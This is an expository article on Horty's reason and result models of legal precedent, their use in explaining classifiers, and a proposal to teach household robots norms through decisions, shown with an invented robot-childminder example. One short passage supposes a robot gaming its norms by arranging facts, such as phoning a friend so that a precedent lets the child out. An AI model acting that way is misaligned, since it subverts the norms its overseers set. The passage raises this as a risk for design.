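# Learning Norms and Explaining Classifiers with Precedent-Based Reason Models

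## Factors, precedents and the reason model

The reason model is a formal account of how decided cases constrain later ones. The philosopher John Horty developed it for the common law, the body of law that judges in countries such as England and the United States build up through their rulings. Unlike a statute, which sets out a rule in advance, a common-law decision settles a particular dispute and then constrains later courts, while leaving them room to respond to new circumstances. Lawyers apply this doctrine of precedent every day, but Horty (2025) notes in his book *The Logic of Precedent* that a satisfactory theory of it has been much harder to find. His theory starts from the idea that a decision adds a ranking of reasons to the law. When there are reasons on both sides, a court that finds for one side treats some considerations as weightier than others, and later courts must not contradict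 that ranking.

Researchers in artificial intelligence have found two uses for the model outside the courts. The first is to give machines norms. *Towards a generalized Reason model* (Thoelke, 2024) describes the two usual ways of doing this: people write the norms by hand in a logical language, or a learning algorithm extracts them from data. Both fall short on properties such as scalability or transparency, and Thoelke considers Horty's model a suitable framework for combining them. Ilaria Canavotto and Horty have proposed using the model to build up a machine's normative knowledge one decision at a time.

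The second use is to justify the output of a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "grant" or "refuse" for loan applications. Developers usually build one by running a learning algorithm on training data, a collection of past examples that whoever prepared the data has labelled with their classes. Suppose an applicant is refused a loan and asks why. The program may be proprietary, or so complicated that access to it would not help. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma (2022) therefore argue from the training data instead, much as a lawyer argues from past cases. They would justify the refusal by citing an earlier applicant who was also refused and explaining why the differences between the two applicants do not matter.

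Both uses rest on an analogy between classifiers and courts. *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2022) compares the machine-learning system to a court and its training data to decided cases. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives the analogy a formal basis, which is that a classifier and a body of precedents both map sets of features to decisions.

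The analogy is looser in one respect that matters below, since a label comes without the reasons a court normally gives for its decision.

### Factors, dimensions and the trade secrets cases

The vocabulary comes from two computer programs for American trade secrets law: HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built in the 1980s, and CATO, which Vincent Aleven developed from it in the 1990s. In a typical trade secrets dispute, the plaintiff claims that the defendant misused confidential information. No clear rule settles such disputes, so courts weigh the considerations on each side, and the programs imitated how lawyers argue about that weighing. One side cites a precedent with the outcome it wants. The other side *distinguishes* the precedent, by pointing to a relevant difference between it and the present dispute, or cites a counterexample with the opposite outcome. HYPO and CATO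 produced such debates but did not decide who should win them. Horty asks a question they did not address, namely when precedents leave a court no choice.

A *factor* is a feature that is present or absent in a situation and favours one of two outcomes. The outcome it favours is its *direction*. A *dimension* is a feature with several ordered values, where moving along the order increasingly favours one outcome over the other. In CATO, whether the plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders is a factor. HYPO instead uses a dimension for the number of outsiders who heard the secret, and each additional person helps the defendant. The models take directions as inputs that somebody has to supply.

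Prakken and Ratsma work with six factors from this domain. Three favour the plaintiff: the defendant obtained the secret by *deceiving* the plaintiff, the defendant *bribed* one of the plaintiff's employees, and the plaintiff had taken security *measures*. Three favour the defendant: the information was *obtainable* elsewhere, the product was *reverse-engineerable*, and the plaintiff had *disclosed* the secret to outsiders. They also use two precedents and one new situation.

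| | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | deceived, measures | obtainable, disclosed | plaintiff wins |
| c2 | bribed | obtainable, disclosed | defendant wins |
| F1 | bribed, measures | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | to be decided |

A *fact situation* is the set of factors that describes a situation before anyone decides it, and each row of the table contains one. A *precedent* is a fact situation together with its outcome and, in the reason model, a *stated reason*. The stated reason is the set of factors favouring the winning side that the decision-maker cites as sufficient for the outcome. A *case base* is the set of precedents available for reasoning. F1 is the *focus case*, the new situation to be decided.

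A court's stated reason can include only some of the factors that favored the winner. Liu and colleagues supply stated reasons for these two precedents. In c1 the court cites only the deception, although the plaintiff had also taken security measures. In c2 the court cites only the disclosure, although the information was also obtainable elsewhere.

A fact situation lists only the factors that are present. The fact that the defendant bribed nobody may be neutral rather than a point in the defendant's favour. This matters once the model includes dimensions.

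### The priority order

To state the ranking exactly, let s and t be the two outcomes. For a fact situation X, X(s) is the set of factors in X that favour s, and X(t) is the set that favour t. A *reason* is any set of factors that all favour the same outcome. A precedent is a triple c = (X, R, s), where X is the fact situation, s is the outcome, and R is the stated reason, which must be a subset of X(s).

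The decision in c reveals a *priority order*. Let U be a reason for t and V a reason for s. Then

U <c V exactly when U ⊆ X(t) and R ⊆ V.

The decision ranks the stated reason R, and every set of same-side factors containing it, above every set of opposing factors present in the case. This extends the court's finding in two small ways that are hard to reject. The court found that R outweighs all the opposing factors X(t) together, so R must also outweigh any subset of them. And if R is strong enough, it is still strong enough with further support from the same side.

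Applied to c1, the definition ranks {deceived} above {obtainable, disclosed}. It also ranks {deceived, bribed} above that set, although nobody bribed anyone in c1. The plaintiff in c1 had taken security measures, but the court did not rely on them, so c1 does not rank {measures} alone against anything. It also does not rank the deception against reverse engineering, which was not at issue.

The priority order of a case base ranks U below V if at least one of its precedents does. A case base is *inconsistent* if this order contains two reasons that each rank above the other, and *consistent* otherwise. The case base of c1 and c2 is consistent because a precedent can contradict c1 only by ranking some reason for the defendant above a set that includes the deception, and there was no deception in c2.

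In this model, a court's only duty when adding to a consistent case base is to keep it consistent. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, illustrates the extent of this duty with a small example. An airline refused to let a passenger board with his pet crocodile. The animal was on a leash or in a cage, which favours the passenger's claim of discrimination, but it was also a safety or hygiene risk, which favours the airline. The court found for the airline and cited the risk, so {risk} now ranks above {leash or cage}. A second passenger brings a claim after being refused boarding with her dog. The dog is also restrained and poses a risk, but it is her assistance animal.

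The second court may find for her on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, because the first court never weighed that consideration against anything. It may also follow the first court and find for the airline. It may not find for her on the ground that the dog was on a leash, because that would put {leash or cage} above {risk} and contradict the crocodile case. So a court that departs from an applicable precedent must cite at least one factor that the precedent lacked. Lawyers call this distinguishing, and here it follows from the requirement of consistency alone.

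The same practice is more familiarly described in terms of rules: the crocodile court laid down the rule that airlines may refuse animals that pose a risk, and the dog court added an exception for assistance animals. Legal theorists who hold this view usually add that a later court may only narrow the earlier rule, and that the narrowed rule must still yield the right outcome in the cases that relied on it. These restrictions look sensible but somewhat arbitrary, since it is unclear why a court that may improve a rule may do so only in this way. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty (2015) proves the two descriptions equivalent, which supplies a rationale for the restrictions, and then argues that his own is the better account. He suggests that courts are jointly building a social priority order on reasons, piecemeal and in response to particular circumstances, with no one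 court in charge of the whole.

This is attractive for a machine that is supposed to learn norms from cases, because nobody has to write down a rule with all its exceptions, and a new decision adds to the order without anyone having to revise what is already there.

### When the case base forces an outcome

A court must sometimes reach a particular outcome to keep the case base consistent. A consistent case base *forces* outcome s in a new fact situation when any decision for t, whatever the reason given, would make the case base inconsistent. If neither outcome is forced, the situation is open and the court may develop the law in either direction.

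Read literally, the definition asks for a search through every reason that the losing side could offer. There is a much quicker test. A consistent case base forces s in a new situation Y exactly when it contains a precedent (X, R, s) such that

R ⊆ Y(s) and Y(t) ⊆ X(t).

That is, the new situation contains the precedent's stated reason and has no opposing factor that the precedent lacked.

Passing the test is enough. Suppose a precedent passes it and the court decides Y for t, citing some reason Q. Every factor in Q comes from Y(t), and all of those factors were present in the precedent, so the precedent ranks R above Q. But R is present in t, so the new decision ranks Q above R. These rankings contradict each other whichever Q the court picks.

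For the other direction, suppose no precedent passes the test, and let the court decide Y for t, citing all of Y(t) as its reason. Two decisions for the same side never conflict, since both rank that side's reasons on top, so any inconsistency would have to come from a precedent (X, R, s) decided the other way. Horty (2019), in *Reasoning with dimensions and magnitudes*, shows that if two opposed decisions conflict, each ranks its own stated reason above the other's. The precedent would therefore rank R above Y(t), which requires Y(t) ⊆ X(t), and the new decision would rank Y(t) above R, which requires R ⊆ Y(s). These are the two halves of the test, and by assumption no precedent meets both. The court can therefore decide Y for t without conflict, so s was not forced.

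The test lets the model be applied with little computation. Comparing a new situation with a precedent takes two subset checks, and there is no need to compare precedents with each other.

### Dropping the stated reasons: the result model

Horty's *result model*, a name he takes from the legal theorist Larry Alexander, uses only the facts and outcomes of precedents. It can therefore be applied to labelled data, which rarely comes with stated reasons, and it suits the position of some legal theorists who doubt that courts' formulations of their reasons should be binding. Mullins connects the model with an influential argument by the jurist Arthur Goodhart, who held that a precedent's material facts and outcome bind later courts, and who gave little weight to the opinion in which the judges explained their decision.

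The result model rests on the *a fortiori constraint*, which says that if a precedent was decided for an outcome, any situation at least as strong for that outcome as the precedent must be decided the same way. In law, an *a fortiori* argument holds that what was true in a weaker case must be true in a stronger one. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) states the constraint in terms of factors. A new case should follow a precedent if it has at least the factors that supported the precedent's outcome and no factors against that outcome that the precedent lacked. A case base is consistent in this model if none of its cases violates the constraint.

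Formally, the result model is the reason model with every stated reason set to the maximum, R = X(s). The first half of the test becomes X(s) ⊆ Y(s), which means the new situation must contain every factor that helped the winner in the precedent. The second half is unchanged. This is the most cautious interpretation of a precedent, because it requires all of the winner's factors when nobody has said which were sufficient.

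The trade secrets precedents show how this caution leaves open some disputes that the reason model decides. Suppose that in a new dispute the defendant deceived the plaintiff, the information was obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. These are the facts of c1 without the security measures. Under the result model, neither precedent settles the dispute. The plaintiff cannot rely on c1, because the plaintiff there had taken security measures, and the defendant cannot rely on c2, because it involved no deception. Under the reason model, c1 forces a win for the plaintiff, because the court in c1 held that deception was enough to outweigh the same opposing factors and did not rely on the security measures. Six factors allow 64 fact situations. With this stated reason, c1 forces the outcome in 16 of them under the reason model, compared with 8 under the result model.

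F1 remains open under both. Here the defendant bribed an employee, the plaintiff had taken measures, the product was reverse-engineerable and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. The plaintiff might cite c1, but F1 has no deception in it, and it has a factor for the defendant, reverse engineering, that c1 lacked. Either difference is enough to release the court from c1. For the defendant c2 looks more promising, since its stated reason, the disclosure, is present in F1. But the plaintiff in F1 had taken security measures and the plaintiff in c2 had not, so c2 does not force the outcome either. (The result model adds a second obstacle. The information in c2 was obtainable elsewhere, and in F1 it was not.)

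Either side may win in F1, but precedent still limits the reasons a court can give. A court that finds for the defendant may cite the reverse engineering, the disclosure or both. A court that finds for the plaintiff cannot cite the bribery alone, because the secret had been disclosed and c2 ranks {disclosed} above {bribed}. Its stated reason must include the security measures. If the court in c2 had cited both the disclosure and the availability elsewhere, the bribery alone would have been an acceptable reason in F1. The result model cannot express these limits, because its decisions have no stated reasons.

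Liu and colleagues prove a theorem linking these definitions to classifiers. Their classifiers assign every possible combination of factors one of three outputs: a win for the plaintiff, a win for the defendant, or a question mark for situations that could go either way. The classifiers must also be monotone for both sides, which means that if a side wins in some situation, it must still win when factors for it are added or factors against it are removed. A case base in the result model is consistent exactly when some classifier of this kind gives every precedent its actual outcome.

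Under the theorem for the reason model, the classifier must give the precedent's outcome to a reduced situation that contains only the stated reason and the opposing factors, without the winner's other factors. For c1, this is the dispute without security measures described above. A stated reason therefore has the same effect as a label on a second, harder example that no court has ever seen. Someone who labels an example and adds "because of the deception" has in effect also labelled the weakest situation in which that explanation would still hold, which a bare label does not do.

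How firmly stated reasons constrain real courts is disputed. Mullins describes a practice he calls restrictive reinterpretation. A court that wants to escape a precedent sometimes argues that a fact was necessary to the earlier decision, even though the earlier court never relied on it. In the dispute that lacks security measures, a later court might argue that the decision in c1 also required the plaintiff to have protected the secret. This expands the stated reason of c1 from {deceived} to {deceived, measures}, so c1 no longer applies. Mullins extends the model to allow such moves and finds that, if courts may make them without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model, because any stated reason can be expanded to include everything that favoured the winner and so no longer binds later courts as originally stated.

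He does not conclude that the reason model is wrong. In his view, restrictive reinterpretation is a constrained form of overruling that needs its own justification. It differs in kind from distinguishing because it alters the precedent, which distinguishing leaves intact. He also suggests plausible further limits on reinterpretation that would keep the two models distinct. The formal argument cannot establish whether courts observe such limits, which is an empirical question. The problem is easier to control in a machine, since its designers can prevent the program from rewriting the reasons it was given.

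### Dimensions, and what becomes of stated reasons

Most training data contains numbers and grades, so both uses of the model need dimensions as well as factors. The result model extends easily to dimensions. A fact situation now assigns a value to every dimension, and a case base forces an outcome if it contains a precedent with that outcome and the new situation is at least as favourable to the outcome as the precedent on every dimension. Van Woerkom and colleagues illustrate this with judgements of how likely an offender is to reoffend, based on age, number of prior offences and sex. They assume that more priors mean higher risk and that greater age means lower risk, since people tend to stop offending as they get older. If a man of 45 with four priors counts as high risk, then a man of 30 with five priors must too. If the precedent is instead a man of 25 with four priors, it does not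 force an outcome for the man of 30. His extra prior suggests higher risk but his greater age suggests lower risk, and the model has no way to weigh one against the other.

Prakken and Ratsma rework the trade secrets cases in the same way. They rank security measures on a four-step scale: minimal measures, controlled access to the premises, restrictions on entry by visitors, and restrictions on entry by employees. They measure disclosure by the number of outsiders told. The remaining factors become dimensions with two values, present and absent. The plaintiff restricted entry by visitors and told 20 outsiders in c1, took minimal measures and told 5 in c2, and controlled access to the premises and told 10 in F1. F1 is still open because it is weaker for the plaintiff than c1 and weaker for the defendant than c2. It is weaker for the plaintiff because there was no deception, the product was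 reverse-engineerable, and now also because the measures were laxer. It is weaker for the defendant because the measures were stricter and the information was not obtainable elsewhere.

The definition requires the values on each dimension to be ordered so that moving in one direction always favours the same outcome. It therefore cannot represent blood pressure in a medical example, where very low and very high values both suggest disease and the values in between suggest its absence.

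Stated reasons are much harder to carry over to dimensions. Horty generalises them in the seemingly obvious way, by letting a reason for side s be that the value on some dimension favours s at least as strongly as a given reference value. For example, a reason can be that the plaintiff's security measures were at least as strict as controlled access. As before, a decision ranks its stated reason, and any reason at least as strong, above all opposing reasons that held in the case. Horty proves that, with dimensions, this reason model forces exactly the same outcomes as the result model, so the stated reasons have no effect on which outcomes are forced.

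A variation on c1 shows how this happens. Suppose the court in c1 had ruled for the plaintiff because the defendant used deception and the plaintiff had at least controlled access to the premises. A new dispute is identical to c1, except that the plaintiff controlled access but did nothing about visitors. The first court's reason still applies, but the new court may find for the defendant on the ground that the security measures went *no further* than controlled access. This ground did not hold in c1, where the plaintiff had gone further, so the decision in c1 gave no reason priority over it. The new decision is therefore consistent with the case base, and the first court's threshold has had no effect.

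The general proof uses the same method. Suppose the result model does not force s in a new situation. Then for every precedent decided for s, the new situation is weaker for s on at least one dimension. The court picks one such dimension for each precedent and cites the new situation's values on these dimensions together as its reason for t. Every precedent decided for s does not satisfy at least one part of this reason, so none of them ranks anything above it, and the decision for t causes no conflict. The reason model therefore does not force s either. The converse, that the reason model forces whatever the result model forces, holds with or without dimensions.

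Unlike a factor, which favours only one side, a value on a dimension can support either side, depending on whether it is described as "at least this much" or "no more than this much". Horty shows this by translating ordinary factor cases into a setting with just two dimensions, one for each side. The value on a side's dimension is the set of factors in its favour, and larger sets favour it more. The translation preserves the constraints of the result model but not those of the reason model. In the dispute that resembles c1 without the security measures, the defendant can now win on the ground that the factors for the plaintiff amount to no more than deception. That ground was unavailable in the original setting, because a factor that favours the plaintiff, however weak, can never support the defendant.

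This result matters more for teaching norms to machines than for explaining classifiers. Prakken and Ratsma use the result model and treat its differences from the reason model as irrelevant to their purpose. Their training data has labels without reasons, so they lose nothing when the two models coincide. But someone who teaches a machine norms through decisions with reasons loses the benefit of giving those reasons as soon as a feature has more than two values, unless the model can be repaired.

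Horty offers two repairs in the 2019 paper. The first requires a court's reason to be *separated* from the stated reason of any precedent that applies to the new situation and supports the opposite outcome, meaning that the two must concern different dimensions. In the variation on c1, the first court's reason already concerned security measures, so the second court could not base its own reason on them, and the plaintiff would win. The second repair admits only *acceptable* reasons and leaves open what makes a reason acceptable. On one interpretation, the reference values must be salient points on the scale, which prevents a court from drawing a line exactly where the present dispute falls. Under either repair, with acceptability suitably defined, the translated factor cases regain the constraints they had before translation. The second repair seems less finished, since its effect depends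 on who decides what is acceptable. Horty's follow-up note, *Modifying the reason model* (2020), proposes a further modification that also keeps the two models distinct when dimensions are present.

In *Representing dimensions within the reason model of precedent* (2018), Adam Rigoni instead gives each dimension a switching point. Values on one side of it favour one party and values on the other side favour the other, so a value behaves like a factor again and only one party can cite it. If controlled access lies on the plaintiff's side of the switching point, the defendant in the variation on c1 cannot use it, and the precedent still binds. However, somebody must fix a switching point for every dimension before any case arises. Prakken and Ratsma observe that it is often hard to say in advance whether a particular value favours or opposes an outcome, and that often one can say only which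 side a change in the value would help. For example, few people would dispute that a higher income helps a loan application, but it is harder to name the income at which it stops counting against the applicant and starts counting in their favour.

Trevor Bench-Capon and Katie Atkinson, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, think this effort is unnecessary. They argue (Bench-Capon and Atkinson 2023) that precedential constraint needs only factors, and that dimensions belong to an earlier stage, when a court organises the facts and decides which factors are present. On their account, the court first decides whether telling ten outsiders amounts to disclosure. It then compares the case with precedents on factors alone, and stated reasons keep the force they had in the original model.

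## Building up norms one decision at a time

A robot that looks after a child needs to know many small norms, such as when she may go out to play and which promises still hold. Machine ethics, the field of designing artificial agents that act acceptably, has two established ways to supply this knowledge. Canavotto and Horty proposed a third in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022) to avoid the drawbacks of both.

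In the top-down approach, designers write the norms in a logical language. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, point out that these norms have a clear meaning and lead to intelligible decisions, but that designers have to foresee all the ways context might matter. Even a long written code leaves much unstated. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), a report on a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, includes an example from Louise Dennis, who had helped to formalise the UK Highway Code. Some of its rules, such as the rule that drivers should be considerate to other road users, rely on norms that the code does not state. The code also allows some things those norms would forbid, such as driving at night without headlights in well-lit areas. Exceptions are even harder to specify. Alcaraz (2026), in *What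 if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that designers must find both the reasons that suspend a norm and the reasons that bring it back into force.

In the bottom-up approach, a system learns norms from data or by trial and error. Delphi, for example, is a neural network trained on ethical judgements in ordinary language, and Alcaraz and colleagues say it generalises impressively to new situations. Nobody has to write the norms down, but it is unclear what such a system has learned. Alcaraz and colleagues cite Canavotto and Horty for this objection. A parent who has seen the robot behave well for a month still can't tell which norm it follows when two of them conflict, or whether it would ever break one deliberately. Questioning the machine may not help. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Jan Broersen argued that ChatGPT could answer ethical questions but did not base its own behaviour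 on that knowledge.

### Why the common law

Lawyers can read the norms in the common law even though nobody planned it as a whole. In the abstract of her Dagstuhl talk on joint work with Horty and the philosopher Eric Pacuit, Canavotto describes the common law's growth as piecemeal, distributed and responsive to particular circumstances.

Each of these properties would be useful in a household. Because the process is piecemeal, a parent only has to settle the question that has come up this evening. Because it is distributed, several people can contribute without first agreeing on a set of rules, as long as each new decision is consistent with earlier ones. People also often find it easier to judge a particular situation than to state a rule that gives the right answer in every case.

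In this hybrid approach, the norms come from decisions about particular cases, as in bottom-up learning, but the machine stores them as explicit rankings of reasons that people can inspect. Horty presented the joint work at a workshop in York in November 2023. According to the University of Maryland philosophy department's notice *Ilaria and Jeff at workshop in York* (2023), he discussed the everyday normative reasoning that robotic assistants would need to help people with even simple tasks.

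The comparison with courts somewhat overstates how carefully a household makes decisions. A court hears arguments from both sides and can take months to write its opinion, while a parent may answer the robot in a few seconds while rushing to leave. The reason model gives both decisions the same force.

### The procedure

The robot faces a recurring question with two possible answers, s and t. Its designers have supplied a list of factors and specified which answer each one favors, which is a substantial task. The case base may start empty. When the question comes up, the robot follows the procedure below, which is based on the reason model.

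1. The robot describes the new situation Y by listing the factors present for each outcome, Y(s) and Y(t).
2. It searches the case base for a precedent (X, R, s) that forces an outcome, using the test R ⊆ Y(s) and Y(t) ⊆ X(t). It runs the same test, with s and t exchanged, on precedents decided for t.
3. If a precedent passes, the robot acts on that outcome and cites the precedent as its ground.
4. If none passes, it asks an authorised person for an outcome and a reason. Say the person chooses s and cites the factors Q, which must all come from Y(s).
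5. It checks this answer against every precedent (X, R, t) decided the other way. The two conflict exactly when R ⊆ Y(t) and Q ⊆ X(s). If there is a conflict, the robot shows the person the precedent and asks for a different reason or a different outcome.
6. Once the answer passes, the robot acts on it and stores (Y, Q, s). The priority order now ranks Q above the factors in Y(t).

The condition in step 5 means that the earlier decision-maker's reason is present again, and that everything the new decision-maker cites was also present last time and was outweighed by that reason. The new decision-maker must therefore distinguish the earlier decision, and the robot can name the factors that would do so.

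The person can always give an acceptable answer at step 5. In an open situation, citing all the factors on one side never causes a conflict, as the proof of the quick test showed, so the person can choose either outcome if at least one factor favours it. The check limits only the reasons they may give. It also keeps the case base consistent, because an empty case base contains no conflicts and the robot stores nothing that would introduce one.

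The case base doesn't need to include decisions that a precedent forced. If the robot decides Y for the precedent's own reason R, the new entry would rank R above the subsets of Y(t), which the precedent already does because Y(t) ⊆ X(t). Leaving these entries out keeps the case base small and helps when somebody wants to withdraw a decision.

Step 3 addresses the complaint about inspection. One of the Dagstuhl working groups distinguished explaining how a system reached a decision from justifying the decision, which means arguing that it is reasonable. When the robot childminder cites a precedent, it does both, because the precedent supports the decision and the robot reached the decision by finding that precedent.

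### Five evenings with a robot childminder

Canavotto's abstract mentions a robot childminder as a possible application. The following example of how one might work, including the family and its decisions, is invented and does not come from Canavotto and Horty.

A girl asks the robot whether she may play in the garden. Three factors favour letting her go: a *friend* is waiting outside, she has finished her *homework*, and a parent *promised* that she could. Three favour keeping her in: there is *rain*, it is *late*, and she has a *cough*. Lateness is a matter of degree, but the designers have set a time after which it counts as present. This avoids the trouble that dimensions cause for stated reasons.

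| Evening | For going out | For staying in | Decision | Priority order afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | friend, homework | rain | Mother: go out, because of the friend | {rain} < {friend} |
| 2 | friend | rain, late | Father: stay in, because it is late | {rain} < {friend}; {friend} < {late} |
| 3 | friend | late, cough | Forced: stay in, citing evening 2 | unchanged |
| 4 | friend, promised | late | Grandmother: go out, because of the promise | {rain} < {friend}; {friend} < {late}; {late} < {promised} |
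| 5 | promised | rain | Open | unchanged |

The last column gives only the basic rankings and leaves out those that follow from them.

On the first evening the case base is empty, so the robot has to ask the mother. She lets the girl go out because the girl's friend is waiting. The mother does not mention the homework, so the robot cannot tell from her decision how much weight to give it.

On the second evening the friend is back and it is raining again, but now it is also late. The father may choose either outcome, because the mother's decision did not involve lateness. If he wants to keep the girl in, he cannot cite the rain alone, since the mother ranked the friend above it. He gives the late hour as his reason, and the robot stores his answer.

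The third evening is dry, and the girl has a cough. The robot keeps her in without asking anyone. The father's reason applies again, and the only factor in her favour, the friend, was also present when he decided. The rain has stopped, but this doesn't matter because he did not rely on it. The cough is a further reason to keep her in. Under the result model, the robot would have had to ask because the rain was missing.

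On the fourth evening the grandmother is in charge. It is late, the girl's friend is waiting, and the mother promised at breakfast that the girl could go out. The grandmother first says the girl should go because her friend is waiting. The robot rejects this reason and shows her the father's decision, which gave lateness priority over a waiting friend. She then distinguishes his decision, in the legal sense, by citing the promise, which he never had to consider, and the robot accepts this reason.

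The grandmother could also have cited the friend and the promise together. That would have committed the household to less, because the robot would then have let the girl out on future evenings only when there was both a friend and a promise. By citing the promise alone, she has decided that a promise is enough on any late evening when nothing else counts against going out, including evenings when no friend comes. She may not have thought about those evenings. A reason that cites fewer facts applies to more situations, so a careless answer can create a broader norm than a careful one. A designer could reduce this risk by having the robot read back one or two consequences of the answer before storing it.

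After these four evenings, the robot has stored three precedents, which force the outcome in 22 of the 64 possible situations. Under the result model, they would force it in 11. In this example, asking for the reason as well as the decision doubles the number of situations the robot can decide for itself.

The fifth evening stays open. The girl has been promised that she can go out, and it is raining, but nobody has yet compared a promise with rain. The mother's precedent does not apply because there is no friend outside, and the grandmother's does not apply because it was not raining when she decided. The order ranks the friend above the rain, lateness above the friend and the promise above lateness, but in the reason model it does not follow that the promise outranks the rain.

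Suppose a parent keeps the girl in because of the rain. The robot would accept this, and the rankings would run in a circle from rain through friend, lateness and promise back to rain. Consistency rules out only pairs of reasons that each rank above the other, so longer loops are allowed. A system that gave each factor a fixed numerical weight could not represent such a loop. Some parents would see the loop as a sign that they had made a mistake. Others might say that the evenings were different and that nobody had compared them all. A designer who dislikes loops could make the robot combine rankings into chains. The robot would then ask fewer questions, but it would also act on comparisons that no person had made, and the quick test of checking one precedent at a time would no longer find every forced outcome.

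### Who may decide

A precedent in the reason model does not record who made the decision. If a babysitter answers the robot's first question, that answer binds the parents as firmly as their own answer would.

The order in which people answer also affects the household's norm, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose the grandmother had faced her situation on the second evening and the father had faced his on the fourth. Her first answer, that the friend is reason enough, would be accepted, because nobody would yet have ranked lateness above the friend. To keep the girl in, the father would then have to cite both lateness and rain, because the grandmother's decision would rule out citing lateness alone and the mother's would still rule out citing rain alone. On a dry, late evening with a friend waiting and no other factors present, the robot would send the girl out, whereas in the original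 order it would keep her in.

Courts have the same problem, and they manage it partly through rank. A higher court's decisions bind the courts below it, but a lower court's decisions do not bind the courts above. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* adds the time of decisions and the hierarchy of courts to a formal account of precedent, and uses them to resolve conflicts between cases. A childminder could do something similar by storing the decision-maker's name and the date with each precedent. A parent's decision would then bind the babysitter, but not the other way round. The designers would still have to establish the ranks, and it is hard to see how they could get them from the cases, since two separated parents may disagree about which of them has the final say.

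The Jiminy architecture, which Alcaraz uses in his thesis, handles multiple authorities differently. It represents the arguments of several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement, and combines them in each context to determine which actions the machine may take. All the stakeholders therefore have a say in every decision, including those who are not in the house. However, somebody has to work out their arguments in advance, which Canavotto and Horty hope to avoid.

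Authority also matters when the machine has goals of its own. Alcaraz studies norm avoidance, in which a learning agent games its norms, much as some agents exploit flaws in their reward. This could happen with precedents too. In the run above, a robot designed to keep the girl happy could learn that a waiting friend gets her out into the rain, and then telephone the friend. The procedure would still work correctly at every step, because the reason model only governs what follows from a set of facts. Stopping the robot from arranging those facts would require a separate safeguard.

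### When nobody answers

The procedure assumes that someone will reply in step 4. If the parents are on a plane when an open situation comes up, the reason model gives no further guidance, because both outcomes are consistent with all earlier decisions. Open situations will come up often at first. In the example, 42 of the 64 situations are still open after three stored decisions.

The most obvious solution is a default. The designers could tell the robot to refuse whenever the garden question is open, since keeping a child indoors until someone can be reached is annoying but seldom dangerous. But refusing may be the worse mistake if the question is whether to call a doctor, and waiting for an answer is itself a decision. The designers therefore have to choose a default for each question in advance, which brings back a little of the top-down approach. Some actions, such as pulling a child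 out of the road, probably ought to stay outside the procedure altogether, since no parent would want the robot to consult its case base first.

If the robot stored a default as an ordinary precedent, with reasons it chose itself, it would create a norm without anyone's authority, and the parents would later have to distinguish that decision as if it were one of theirs. A safer design would have the robot keep the default in a separate log and ask the parents about it when they return. They could then decide the situation with more time than they usually have at the garden door.

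The robot could also guess, for instance by following the precedent that shares the most factors with the new situation. Its answer to "why?" would then be weaker, because it could say only that the situation resembled an earlier one, not that the family's earlier decisions left it no choice.

### Distinguishing or overruling

As described, the procedure lets later decision-makers distinguish earlier decisions but never overrule them. The grandmother might believe that the father was wrong on the second evening, but she has no way to tell the robot so. She can only point to a difference between his evening and hers, which here is the promise. Without the promise, her situation would have contained only lateness and the friend, and the robot would have kept the girl in without consulting her.

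This restriction prevents a distracted adult from accidentally undoing somebody else's decision. It also stops a child whose father said no from getting a different answer in the same situation by waiting for her grandmother. And it makes the robot predictable, because new precedents never remove an old one that passes the test. Once the case base forces an outcome in some situation, that outcome stays the same.

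In a household, that permanence soon becomes a problem. A bedtime that suits a child of seven is wrong at ten, but the robot would go on enforcing it. The parents could ask the designers to add a factor, *aged ten or over*, that favours going out. None of the old precedents contains this factor, so it would distinguish new cases from every earlier refusal and reopen those questions, while every earlier permission would remain in force. That suits a growing child, but a new factor helps only when circumstances have changed. It doesn't correct a decision that was a mistake from the start.

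Mistaken decisions need to be overruled, and real legal systems allow this. The UK Supreme Court, for example, can depart from its own precedents. In the formal model, the simplest way to overrule a precedent is to delete it. Deletion only removes rankings, so it cannot make a consistent case base inconsistent. If the father withdrew his decision from the second evening, the situations that only that decision had settled would become open again.

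Not storing forced decisions helps here. Suppose the robot had stored the third evening as a separate precedent, with lateness as the reason. Deleting the father's decision would then not change how lateness and the friend compare, because the third evening's precedent would contain the same ranking.

Deleting a precedent does not undo its influence on later decisions. The grandmother cited the promise only because the robot had rejected her first reason. If the father's decision is deleted, the ranking she settled for remains, and the case base does not record that it was her second choice. A robot that allowed overruling would therefore need to keep rejected answers too, or go back to the people whose decisions the deleted precedent had influenced.

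Allowing decisions to be overruled also means deciding who may overrule them. If everyone may, the grandmother can overrule the father on her next visit, and the case base ends up reflecting whoever decided last. If only the original decision-maker may, nobody can correct the mistakes of a babysitter who has left. Some ranking of authorities seems unavoidable, so that a decision can be overruled only by someone ranked at least as high as the person who made it. The reason model is compatible with many such rankings but gives no grounds for choosing among them. Canavotto has also worked on a different response, set out in *Reasoning with Inconsistent Precedents* (2025), which lets conflicting decisions stand and works out what they still require.

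### What exists so far

The childminder remains a thought experiment. Canavotto and Horty present a formal model and argue for using it, but there appears to be no published report of a robot or program learning norms from real people by this procedure. Their later joint papers, *Reasoning with Hierarchies of Open-Textured Predicates* and *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (both 2023), develop the theory by placing intermediate concepts between the basic factors and the outcome.

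Such a program would be easy to build, since the procedure needs little more than comparisons between short lists, but it is much less certain that people would use it well. An experiment would need to measure how often parents give a reason they would still endorse a week later, and how they react when a robot rejects one. It would also need to measure how many questions the robot asks, because a robot childminder that calls the parents too often would not be much help.

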